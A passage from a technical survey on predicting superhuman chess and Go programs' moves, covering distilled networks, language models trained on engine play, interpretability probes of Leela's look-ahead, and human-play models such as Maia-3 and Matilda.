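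The network's value output often favoured the correct move even when its policy didn't. In one position, a queen sacrifice forced checkmate in three moves. The value output rated the position after the sacrifice as a certain win, but the policy ranked the sacrifice third. In five of the six positions the researchers illustrate, the value output clearly favoured the solution. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is. But the pattern fits the results of Monroe and colleagues, whose 191-million-parameter network solved 93.5% of a smaller set of puzzles when it followed its policy and 97.2% when it compared the values of the positions after each move. A predictor with time for 20 or 30 evaluations may do better to evaluate the position after each move than to rely on the policy alone. Miłosz and colleagues mention that in a related Leela network, later layers sometimes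 override a winning move that earlier layers favoured.

Puzzle solutions are only a stand-in for a target program's moves, though a good one, since Leela with 400 simulations solved 99.6% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles. The network's uncertainty is much greater in quiet positions. Miłosz and colleagues found that, from the normal starting position, it took about 22,000 of the 197,281 possible four-ply openings to account for 95% of the original network's probability. After self-play training with the penalty, 1,600 were enough. That training concentrated the network's probabilities for the sake of winning games, so they are probably a worse forecast than the original's of how Leela's search divides its visits.

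### Language models

General language models can also learn from a chess program's choices. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes several attempts, including a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on positions paired with Stockfish's best moves. It reports that the model produced a legal move 99.1% of the time. This is an easy standard to meet, since choosing at random from the list of legal moves would score 100%.

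Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, tried to teach a model the reasons for Stockfish's moves as well as the moves themselves. They had Stockfish solve about 40,000 puzzles and gave its principal variations to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which they asked to write analyses that arrived at Stockfish's moves as if it had not been given the answers. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on these analyses, then trained it further on new puzzles, rewarding it whenever its move matched Stockfish's.

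On 900 test puzzles, the small model, called C1, found the right first move 48.1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written C1's lessons, scored 40.8% without Stockfish's help. The larger models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored 75.4% and 76.7%, but GPT-5 wrote about 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per puzzle, while C1 wrote fewer than 200. Before the practice stage, C1's accuracy rose from 20.1% with 8,000 lessons to 40.9% with 39,000, and showed no sign of levelling off.

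Each of these puzzles has a single best move, confirmed by Stockfish, so the scores in effect measure how often a model matches Stockfish on positions that are easy to score. The specialised networks do much better. The largest ChessBench network solved 95.4% of its puzzles, and it had to find every move of the solution, not just the first. The puzzle sets differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. General models have improved since GPT-5, so the gap may have narrowed.

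The strongest language model of this kind gets its chess ability from Leela. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a Leela network to a small language model and trained the connection, first with questions such as which pieces stand on a given line. The combined system, QUEEN, names a move, gives the moves it expects to follow and explains both in words. It then improved through training that resembles AlphaZero's. In each round, it analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, combined the analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and learned to produce that explanation directly.

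Seven rounds raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. Bhaskar and colleagues measured playing strength and puzzle solving, not agreement with a program in ordinary positions, so QUEEN's results can't be compared with ChessBench's 63%. The results suggest that QUEEN's ability comes from the Leela network inside it, which already plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The language model receives the output of each of that network's 15 layers, not just its final choice of move.

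## Reading a program's coming moves from inside its network

Anyone with access to the program's network can look at its activations, the numbers it computes between the input position and the output. The policy already gives the network's next move, so the activations are of interest mainly for predicting the moves after it. If a network prefers a sacrifice because it leads to checkmate, its activations may encode the checkmating move before the sacrifice is played.

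Monroe and colleagues point out that Leela's recent networks are convenient to study because they keep separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can tie an activation to a square. Most of these studies use a network that represents each square with 768 numbers and has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Components called attention heads move information between squares. The network scores each move using only the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

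### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, without changing the network itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights w for each possible answer *k* and scores that answer by multiplying the weights with the activations *g* and adding up the results:

score(k) = w_k · g

The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues used probes to search AlphaZero for human chess concepts, such as the advantage of having both bishops. That one was clearest in the middle and late layers, and only late in training. (McGrath and several of the same colleagues later helped to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.)

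An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could perhaps learn to tell whether the number of pieces on the board is odd, since that follows from the input, but whether the number is odd probably doesn't affect the network's choice of move. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations that carry it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

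*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues that used both tools. Their network had learned Othello from lists of moves, without any picture of the board. A probe recovered the contents of over 98% of the squares from the network's activations, while the same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights. When the researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

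Interventions are useful even to someone who only wants good predictions, because they give a reason to trust the probe in new positions. If the network's choice depends on the information the probe reads, the two should stay connected in those positions, whereas a mere correlation in the training positions may not hold elsewhere.

### A move two turns ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves in Leela's policy network, without its search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line, and kept those that met three conditions:

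- A tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves, so simple patterns were probably not enough.
- The main network gave at least 50% to each of the player's moves.
- The tiny network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the line was fairly forced.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The probe had to predict this third move from the network's activations on the starting position.

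The probe first scores every square *y* as the place where the third move might land:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

Here h_y holds the activations of square *y*, h_1 holds those of the square where the first move lands, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. A second probe of the same form then finds the square where the piece starts. The published accuracy curve, which counts only the landing square, peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%.

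An easier way to predict these moves is to play Leela's first choice, then the tiny network's top reply, and then run Leela's policy again on the new position. On these puzzles this always gives the right third move, because the selection rules guarantee it. The probe's 92% doesn't improve on this method, but it is interesting for how much the probe can recover from a single run of the network.

### What the interventions changed

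Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for changes that ruined the best move according to Leela but made little difference to the tiny network. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on the original position but replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

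They measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched every other square one at a time, except the altered square and the first move's landing square. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

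The important square changed from layer to layer. In early layers it was the one Jenner and colleagues had altered, in middle layers it was the landing square of the third move, and in late layers it was the landing square of the first. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the future move back to the present one. Jenner and colleagues blocked that head's connection between the two squares by setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

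The researchers also found attention heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the puzzles tested this way, the log-odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect, which suggests that the network was using the consequences of that particular move.

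Sacrifices make up much of this evidence. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece there. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, and for the head in layer 12 the result reversed, so that blocking the other connections mattered more than blocking the one between the two landing squares. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

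*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) continued this work and found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looked ahead depended strongly on the position. The paper also found evidence that the network represents several possible lines.

### Could the probe be finding the move itself?

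A probe trained on activations might work out the answer from the board instead of reading an answer the network has already computed. Jenner and colleagues' random network is a fairly weak control for this because random weights scramble the description of the board. A probe may fail on the scrambled description even if it could have predicted the move from a clear one.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used a stricter control. It studied an image-generating model that had learned to draw its chosen move on a picture of the board, and trained probes to find the opponent's reply and the move after that. Squares from the earlier moves didn't count as possible answers, since the reply is often a capture on the square the model had just marked. Comparison probes received other inputs, including a description of the board with the correct first move. The model's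 activations still gave better predictions than any of these inputs, so the probes weren't just guessing an obvious reply.

This doubt doesn't apply to activation patching, which uses no probe. But with patching we can learn only that a square matters, not which move the network has represented there, so we need both methods.

### Winning moves that later layers override

A network can compute a good move and then choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They skipped all the layers after a given point and passed the activations to the output stage. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They had these shortened networks play each other.

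| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Leaving out just the last layer lowers the network's rating by about 600 points, so the shortened network should score about 3% against the full one. The rank correlation between a layer's ordering of the moves and the final ordering also stays low until about layer 12. Stopping a network early is therefore a poor way to predict its output, whereas stopping a search one ply early usually gives the same move.

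In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same conditions as Jenner and colleagues, to compare with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. About 46% ended in checkmate.

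The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Blocking the connection in layer 12 again lowered the probability of the right move, in one puzzle from 5.8% to 1.0%. Someone who used the probe to find the winning line and predicted that the network would play it would have been wrong about the first move in every forgotten puzzle.

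### Why the network prefers the safer move

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play. To measure it, they used parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each part *c*, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before it)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*. In ordinary positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

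They then pushed the activations after layer 13 in a direction that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Pushing in random directions had much less effect. The result supports their explanation, though they haven't worked out how the network implements the preference. Miłosz and colleagues suggest that further training on game results can correct the same kind of mistake.

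A preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad, but in puzzles the winning move often looks reckless. The forgotten puzzles therefore don't show how often this happens in ordinary games.

### Predicting the program with its search

Leela normally chooses its move after a search, so it does not necessarily repeat the policy's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full program on the forgotten puzzles with the usual policy from the final layer and with a policy taken from layer 13, before the final layer could override it.

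| Positions searched | Solved with final layer's policy | Solved with layer 13's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the ordinary program searches 2,048 positions, it finds nearly all the winning moves that its policy rejected. In these puzzles, the move from layer 13 therefore predicts the program's play better than the network's output does. The search corrects the policy because the value output usually identifies the win once the search has tried the move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the solution above the position after the network's choice.

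In the solved puzzles, though, layer 13 has the right move only 76.7% of the time, while the final layer always has it. Across both sets, the final layer's choice is right in about 73% of the puzzles and layer 13's in about 68%. Reading the earlier layer would help only if the predictor could tell which kind of position it was facing. Running a short search is much simpler, and searching just eight positions solves over half of the forgotten puzzles and nearly all of the others.

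The search also makes later moves easier to predict, because it outputs a principal variation that lists them. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict the moves that the full program later plays in a game. Such a test would have to show that the probe provides predictive information that the principal variation doesn't.

### Tracing one decision

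A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead split the calculations of a newer Leela network into many "features", only a few of which are active at any time. To interpret each feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active. One feature marks the opponent's knights, and another marks squares that the opponent's rook defends along its row.

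They then switched features off, one at a time, to find which ones affected the probability of a given move. Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen capture.

| Change | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
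| None | 28.8% |
| Weaken the link from White's bishop on d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Push strongly against the same bishop features | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The bishop protects the queen on h7, so it makes sense that the checkmate depends on the bishop. Black's rook doesn't defend h7, and making the network treat it as a defender lowers the move's probability. The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate, but it seems to make the network give too much weight to defence. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn from the actual board, the move's probability rose to 91.7%.

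The network's top two moves usually depend on different features. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. This overlap averaged 7%. It was 1.6% when one move clearly stood out and 8.4% when none did. The result helps explain how a network can evaluate several moves in parallel, but it adds little to a prediction, since the policy's probabilities already show whether one move stands out.

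Individual features are also unreliable predictors of coming moves. Lin and colleagues interpret one feature as marking squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate. Such a threat existed in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where such a threat existed. Other features may cover the rest, and a predictor would then have to combine many of them.

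The word "grandmaster-level" in the paper's title also needs care. Miłosz and colleagues, who worked with the same network, avoid the word because the evidence comes mostly from fast online games and matches against programs. Nobody has tested these networks without search in long games under normal tournament conditions. A full search would almost certainly find the checkmate on h7, since Leela's search recognises checkmate from the rules, without the network's evaluation.

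### Planned routes in Sokoban

The clearest examples of a readable plan come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies learned by trial and error and plays without a search program. It is a useful model case, but its puzzles are small and it isn't a superhuman player.

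In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The correct answers came from what the player later did, so the probes predicted its real behaviour rather than an ideal solution.

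Each probe used only the activations at the square in question and had just 160 parameters, so it could do little to solve the puzzle itself. The probes still did far better than ones that received the board directly. The researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from the boxes to their targets. In some puzzles the arrows first followed a shorter but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues were also able to steer the player by changing the plan inside the network.

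In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a network of the same design stores its plan in a form that can be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means the player will push a box from there in a particular direction, such as left. Short-term channels are good predictors of moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later moves. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions at different times.

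Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the player depends on these channels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Part of the difference arises because there are more route channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

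They also edited the stored plan to change the player's next step, and counted how often this worked.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next step | 99–100% |
| Channels for box routes | 86.3% |
| Box routes, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Channels for the player's own route | 53.2% |
| The player's own route, using a probe | 20.7% |

The player's own route matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. The test included steps where it was pushing one, which lowered the success rate. The gap between 53.2% and 20.7% shows that a probe can predict behaviour well and still miss much of what controls it.

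Sokoban is also easier to predict than chess because it has no opponent and each push has only one possible result. The Sokoban network carries its plan in memory from one step to the next. Leela's network has no such memory, so after the opponent replies, it calculates everything again from the new position and the seven before it. A line that a probe found one turn earlier therefore does not directly influence the next move.

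## Why models of human play miss superhuman moves

A predictor without access to the target program or a comparable one can still use a model of human play. Strong programs often make moves a person would also make, such as recapturing a piece, so a network that predicts human moves should get at least those right.

### Training a network on people's games

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced the Maia networks, the first well-known models of human play. They have the same design as AlphaZero's network but were trained on Lichess games between people instead of self-play. There is a separate network for each of nine rating ranges, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, each trained on 12 million games. The training method is the same as for a network that learns to predict a program's moves, except that the correct answer is the move the person played,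 even if it was a blunder. Once trained, the networks predict moves without searching.

Each network was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had trained on, with match rates of 51–53%. Limiting the search of Stockfish, a strong chess program, made it weaker but did not make it play like a weaker person. At search depths from 1 to 15, it matched people's moves 33–41% of the time, and at every depth it matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated players.

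Later models use one network for all skill levels, with both players' ratings as inputs. Maia-2 combines the ratings with features of the board. Allie, from *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. It also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, uses the Chessformer design, which they also trained to predict Leela. The match rates below all come from the same 884,049 positions in fast games between people.

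| Model | Match rate with people |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Part of the progress comes from showing the network the moves that led to the current position, since a person's earlier moves give clues to their plans and weaknesses. Adding the seven previous positions raised the match rate of a small version of Maia-3 from 54.0% to 55.4%. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) also added the time left on the clock, which raised the rate by another 2.4 percentage points. Much of this information reflects human habits and nerves, so it probably helps less in predicting a program's moves.

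### Which way the comparison runs

The strongest version of Leela in the Maia study correctly predicted people's moves at most 46% of the time. The rate can be very different when a model of human play predicts a program's moves instead.

Suppose that in every position people choose move A 51% of the time and move B 49% of the time. A good model of human play always predicts A. If a program always plays A, it matches people 51% of the time, and the model predicts all of its moves. If the program always plays B, it matches people 49% of the time, and the model predicts none of its moves. So when a program matches people about half the time, a human model's accuracy in predicting that program could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

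McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often the Maia networks chose the same move as Leela and Stockfish. The first row of the table uses games between 1900-rated players, and the other rows use positions from all nine rating ranges.

| | Strongest Leela tested | Stockfish at depth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| People rated 1900–1999 | 46% | 41% |
| Maia trained on 1100–1199 | 57% | 42% |
| Maia trained on 1500–1599 | 60% | 44% |
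| Maia trained on 1900–1999 | 63% | 46% |
| The other program | 47% | 47% |

The last Maia network matched the moves of the people it had learned from 53% of the time, and it predicted Leela's moves better than that. One likely reason is that people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, while a given version of Leela is much more consistent. Maia also shares its network design with Leela, which may explain why it matches Leela's moves much more often than Stockfish's.

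The Stockfish column is a fairer test of what human games alone can provide. A model of good club players predicted Stockfish almost as well as Leela did, and about as well as unrelated programs predict each other in similarity tests. So in these positions, human models don't miss Stockfish's moves unusually often. But training on players rated 800 points higher raised agreement with Stockfish by only 4 percentage points. If that trend continued linearly, a model of 2900-rated players would agree with Stockfish about 51% of the time.

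The rate for actual players at that level is close to this figure. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) compared the moves of Lichess players rated above 2800 with a 14-ply Stockfish search of the moves Maia-3 rated most likely. Its counts imply that the players chose the move Stockfish scored highest about 49% of the time.

### What AlphaGo Zero's 50% means

Go programmers trained networks on human games before chess programmers did. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) report that their network predicted 55% of professionals' moves, which they equate with the accuracy of a 6-dan player, a very strong amateur. Google's *AlphaGo* reports that the first AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million moves by human experts and reached 57%. DeepMind then trained it further through self-play, because the goal was to beat the best players,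 not only imitate them.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned entirely from self-play. DeepMind compared its network with one trained on human games. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero played better. The first choice of AlphaGo Zero's network matched the professional's move in about 50% of positions at best.

Many Go positions have several good moves, so this result doesn't mean that professionals choose the wrong move half the time. A 6-dan player who matches professionals' moves 55% of the time also disagrees with them in nearly half of positions. The result does show that learning to play better and learning to predict people are different goals.

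It also measures how well the program predicts people, which is less useful than knowing how often the human-trained network would have predicted AlphaGo Zero's moves. As the example with moves A and B shows, that second rate could be well above or below 50%.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of a superhuman program playing a move to which a model of human play gave a very low probability. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture says came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The example is relevant here because the model of human play is the predictor and the program is the target.

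The human model gave the played move a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a log-loss of 9.2. With 36 stones already on the board, there were about 325 empty points, and guessing randomly among them would have predicted the move better, with a loss of 5.8.

Google gives the same estimate, 1 in 10,000, for the 78th move of the fourth game, which Lee himself played on his way to his only win. The estimates could still be right, because a person can be expected to play some very unlikely move now and then. A Go position may have 300 such moves. If each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person will play one of them in about 3% of positions, or roughly three times in a game of 100 turns.

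Move 37 is weak evidence about how well human models predict AlphaGo in general, because people remember it for being strange and for AlphaGo winning the game. A match rate would also include the hundreds of AlphaGo moves that nobody discusses, many of which the human model may have ranked first.

The estimate also depends on when the people in the training data were playing. KataGo has a separate network that imitates human players, and users can set it to an amateur rank or to professional play of a given year. Carlson found that it matched professionals' moves 52.1% of the time in games from 2014–15 and 55.5% in games from 2025. Professionals now study with programs, which may have made their choices more alike. If they also play more like the programs, a model of recent professionals should predict the programs better. Researchers could test this by setting the network to different years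 and comparing how well it predicts AlphaGo's games.

### Why the program's own games may be different

Apart from move 37, all these comparisons use positions from human games. As with ChessBench, the match rates may therefore not hold in games between programs.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and Leela predicted people's moves more accurately when the best move was much better than the second best. Blunders often create such positions because they give the opponent one obviously good reply. Strong programs blunder much less, so their games may contain fewer easy predictions. Suppose a model of human play predicts a program's move in 80% of easy positions and 40% of the others. If 40% of the positions in human games are easy, the model predicts the program's move in 56% of positions from those games. If only 20% are easy in the program's own games, it predicts 48% of the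 moves there, although the model and the program are the same.

The difference could also go the other way, because programs play on in drawn endgames that people would abandon, and some of these leave few reasonable moves. But a model of human play has another disadvantage, because programs' games can reach positions unlike any in its training data. Match rates fell sharply when researchers gave a network trained on Stockfish's moves unfamiliar positions, and a network trained on people's moves could have the same problem.

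Someone could easily test this by running Maia-3 on the published games of a computer chess championship and counting how often its predictions match each program's moves. They could then repeat the count on positions from human games, with the same programs choosing the moves. The difference between the two match rates would show how much the rate depends on the source of the positions.

### Setting the rating above the human range

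Since Maia-3 takes ratings as inputs, it is tempting to enter a superhuman one and read off a superhuman move. Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) · e_weak + (k/5000) · e_strong

A rating of 1500 gives the weak list a weight of 0.70 and the strong list 0.30, and a rating of 3600 gives them 0.28 and 0.72, so the formula can take superhuman ratings as input. Allie's version covers ratings from 500 to 3000, so a rating of 3600 would give the weak list a weight of −0.24 and the strong list 1.24.

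But Maia-3's output may not be meaningful even when its input is valid. It had no examples of players rated 5000, so it had to learn the strong list from mixtures at much lower ratings. Monroe and colleagues gave each 100-point range from 600 to 2600 an equal share of the training games, and gave all ratings above 2600 combined the same share as one of those ranges. Carlson points out that nothing in that top group separates a player rated 2700 from one rated 3200.

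Carlson raised both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200 in three positions. In the opening and endgame positions, Maia-3's probabilities changed little once the ratings passed 2600. In the middlegame position, the probability of its top move dropped from 65% to 27%. Three positions are a small sample, but there is no obvious reason for slightly stronger players to abandon a move so suddenly, and there is too little training data to support such a change.

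Another problem with the highest-rated games is that many of the "players" are programs. Carlson checked the Lichess accounts in his data and found that openly declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 59–77% of the unfiltered data at ratings of 2900–3000, and 76–98% above 3000. There were practically none between 1000 and 2500. A model trained on unfiltered games could therefore become better at predicting programs at high ratings, but only by distilling the moves of a mixture of unknown programs rather than by extrapolating from human play.

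Even within the human range, setting a model to a high rating doesn't make it play that well. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people on Lichess, with its rating set to match each opponent's. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136. A version that always played its most likely move, instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities, reached 2260. Adding a search, with more simulations in positions where people would think longer, raised its performance to 2528. Allie had learned what strong players' moves tend to look like, but it needed the search to avoid mistakes that those players would see by calculating.

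One way to test extrapolation is to train a model only on players rated below 2000, then check whether it predicts 2500-rated players better with its rating input set to 2500 than to 2000. If it does, the model can be tested on the games of declared bots, which Lichess rates on the same scale as people. If the rating input works above the human range, the match rate for a bot rated 3200 should be highest when the input is set to about 3200. If the match rate peaks at 2600, the higher settings add nothing useful.

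### Randomness in the player and weakness in the model

Maia-3 improved on the previous best match rate by only 1.2 percentage points overall. When predicting very strong players, it improved on the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points. Monroe and colleagues explain the difference by separating prediction error caused by randomness in the player's choices, which no model can remove, from error caused by weakness in the model.

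The paper argues that weak players choose moves for simple reasons but inconsistently. Small models capture most of what can be learned about them, and accuracy in predicting their moves levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to model. Two of the paper's results fit this account. Larger networks improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Information about earlier positions helped most with weak players, perhaps because it showed what kind of player was making the moves.

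For match rates, the division follows from the accuracy ceiling:

1 − match rate = (1 − ceiling) + (ceiling − match rate)

The first term on the right is the loss from randomness, and the second is the loss from the model's weakness. The table applies this to three invented targets, which are weak players, strong players, and a program that always plays the same move in a given position. In these examples, when the model misses the players' most common move, it predicts one that the weak players make 25% of the time, or the strong players 15%.

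| | Weak players | Strong players | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the target plays its most common move (the ceiling) | 52% | 80% | 100% |
| How often the model names that move | 95% | 65% | 50% |
| Match rate | 51% | 57% | 50% |
| Loss from randomness | 48 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Loss from the model's weakness | 1 point | 23 points | 50 points |

The three match rates are similar, but a better model could raise the rate by up to 50 points for the program and by almost nothing for the weak players.

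The division applies quite well to programs in one respect, because a program's ceiling is easier to measure than a person's. A researcher can run a program on the same position a hundred times, but a person asked to repeat a position would remember what they played. A program is also a single player, while a model of 1500-rated players has to predict thousands of people, whose differences count as randomness unless the model knows who is playing.

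"Weakness in the model" covers more kinds of error when the target is a program, though. Some misses occur because the program's search finds something the human model can't detect, and a stronger model could correct these. In other positions, the program's choice between near-equal moves depends on details of its evaluation and search. That choice may be perfectly repeatable, and so not random, but human games contain no information about it.

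It is also unclear whether strong players keep getting more consistent as their ratings rise. Maia-3's accuracy declines for ratings above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the highest achievable accuracy also declines or the model just falls further short of it.

### Adding an engine to a human model

Combining a model of human play with search partly solves this problem. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even ten simulations of search made Maia 5–10 percentage points less accurate at predicting people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that 50 simulations can improve accuracy in both chess and Go. The result depends on the constant c in the search's selection rule, which controls how closely the search follows the human policy. An infinite c would reproduce that policy exactly. With most of the finite values tested,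 search improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves, and some versions won more than 90% of their games against the network without search.

Carlson's hybrid, Matilda, leaves the human model, Maia-3, unchanged and adds a separate engine, Stockfish. Maia-3 lists its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Carlson tested the predictions on games played by people, after removing bots and flagged accounts.

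| Player's rating | Reduction in log-loss compared with Maia-3 |
|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% |

Adding Stockfish's evaluations to Maia-3 raised the match rate from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated above 3000, so at least 6 percentage points of Maia-3's misses there were due to the model rather than to randomness in the players. This group contains only 105 people, but 91% of them became easier to predict. A control network with the same training but no engine evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent for players above 2800, so the extra training games can't explain the gain. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave nearly the same benefit for players rated up to 3000.

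Engine evaluations improved the predictions most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was at least 100 centipawns worse than the best move on the list. By Carlson's counts, about 5% of the positions from players rated above 2800 are in this group, or two in a 40-move game. Keren's cheating experiment showed that one or two moves can decide a game, so someone who copied Maia-3 would probably lose to these players despite matching most of their moves. In these positions, the engine evaluations reduced the log-loss by 41% when the player chose Stockfish's move, but made the prediction slightly worse when the player chose a different one.

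Carlson repeated the experiment in Go with KataGo's human-imitation network and a KataGo search. The search improved predictions of professionals by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025, and made no measurable difference for amateurs. The professionals of 2014–15 had not yet learned from superhuman programs, so the gain for them can't come from memorised computer moves. The comparison with amateurs is less certain because their positions were searched less thoroughly, leaving about two-thirds of the candidate moves unevaluated.

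Carlson built Matilda to predict people by mixing a human model with an engine. Extending it to a superhuman target would be difficult because the engine helps more as the player's rating rises. For a target rated far above 3000, the best mixture might rely almost entirely on the engine, so Matilda would be using one program to predict another, with little help from the human model.

The hybrid also can't raise a move in the ranking if it is outside the list of 16 moves, however good the move is. People rated above 3000 played such moves only 0.3% of the time, but a superhuman program may do so more often. The list covers about half of the legal moves in a typical chess position. In Go, it would cover about 5% of the legal moves at move 37, and a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably not be on it.

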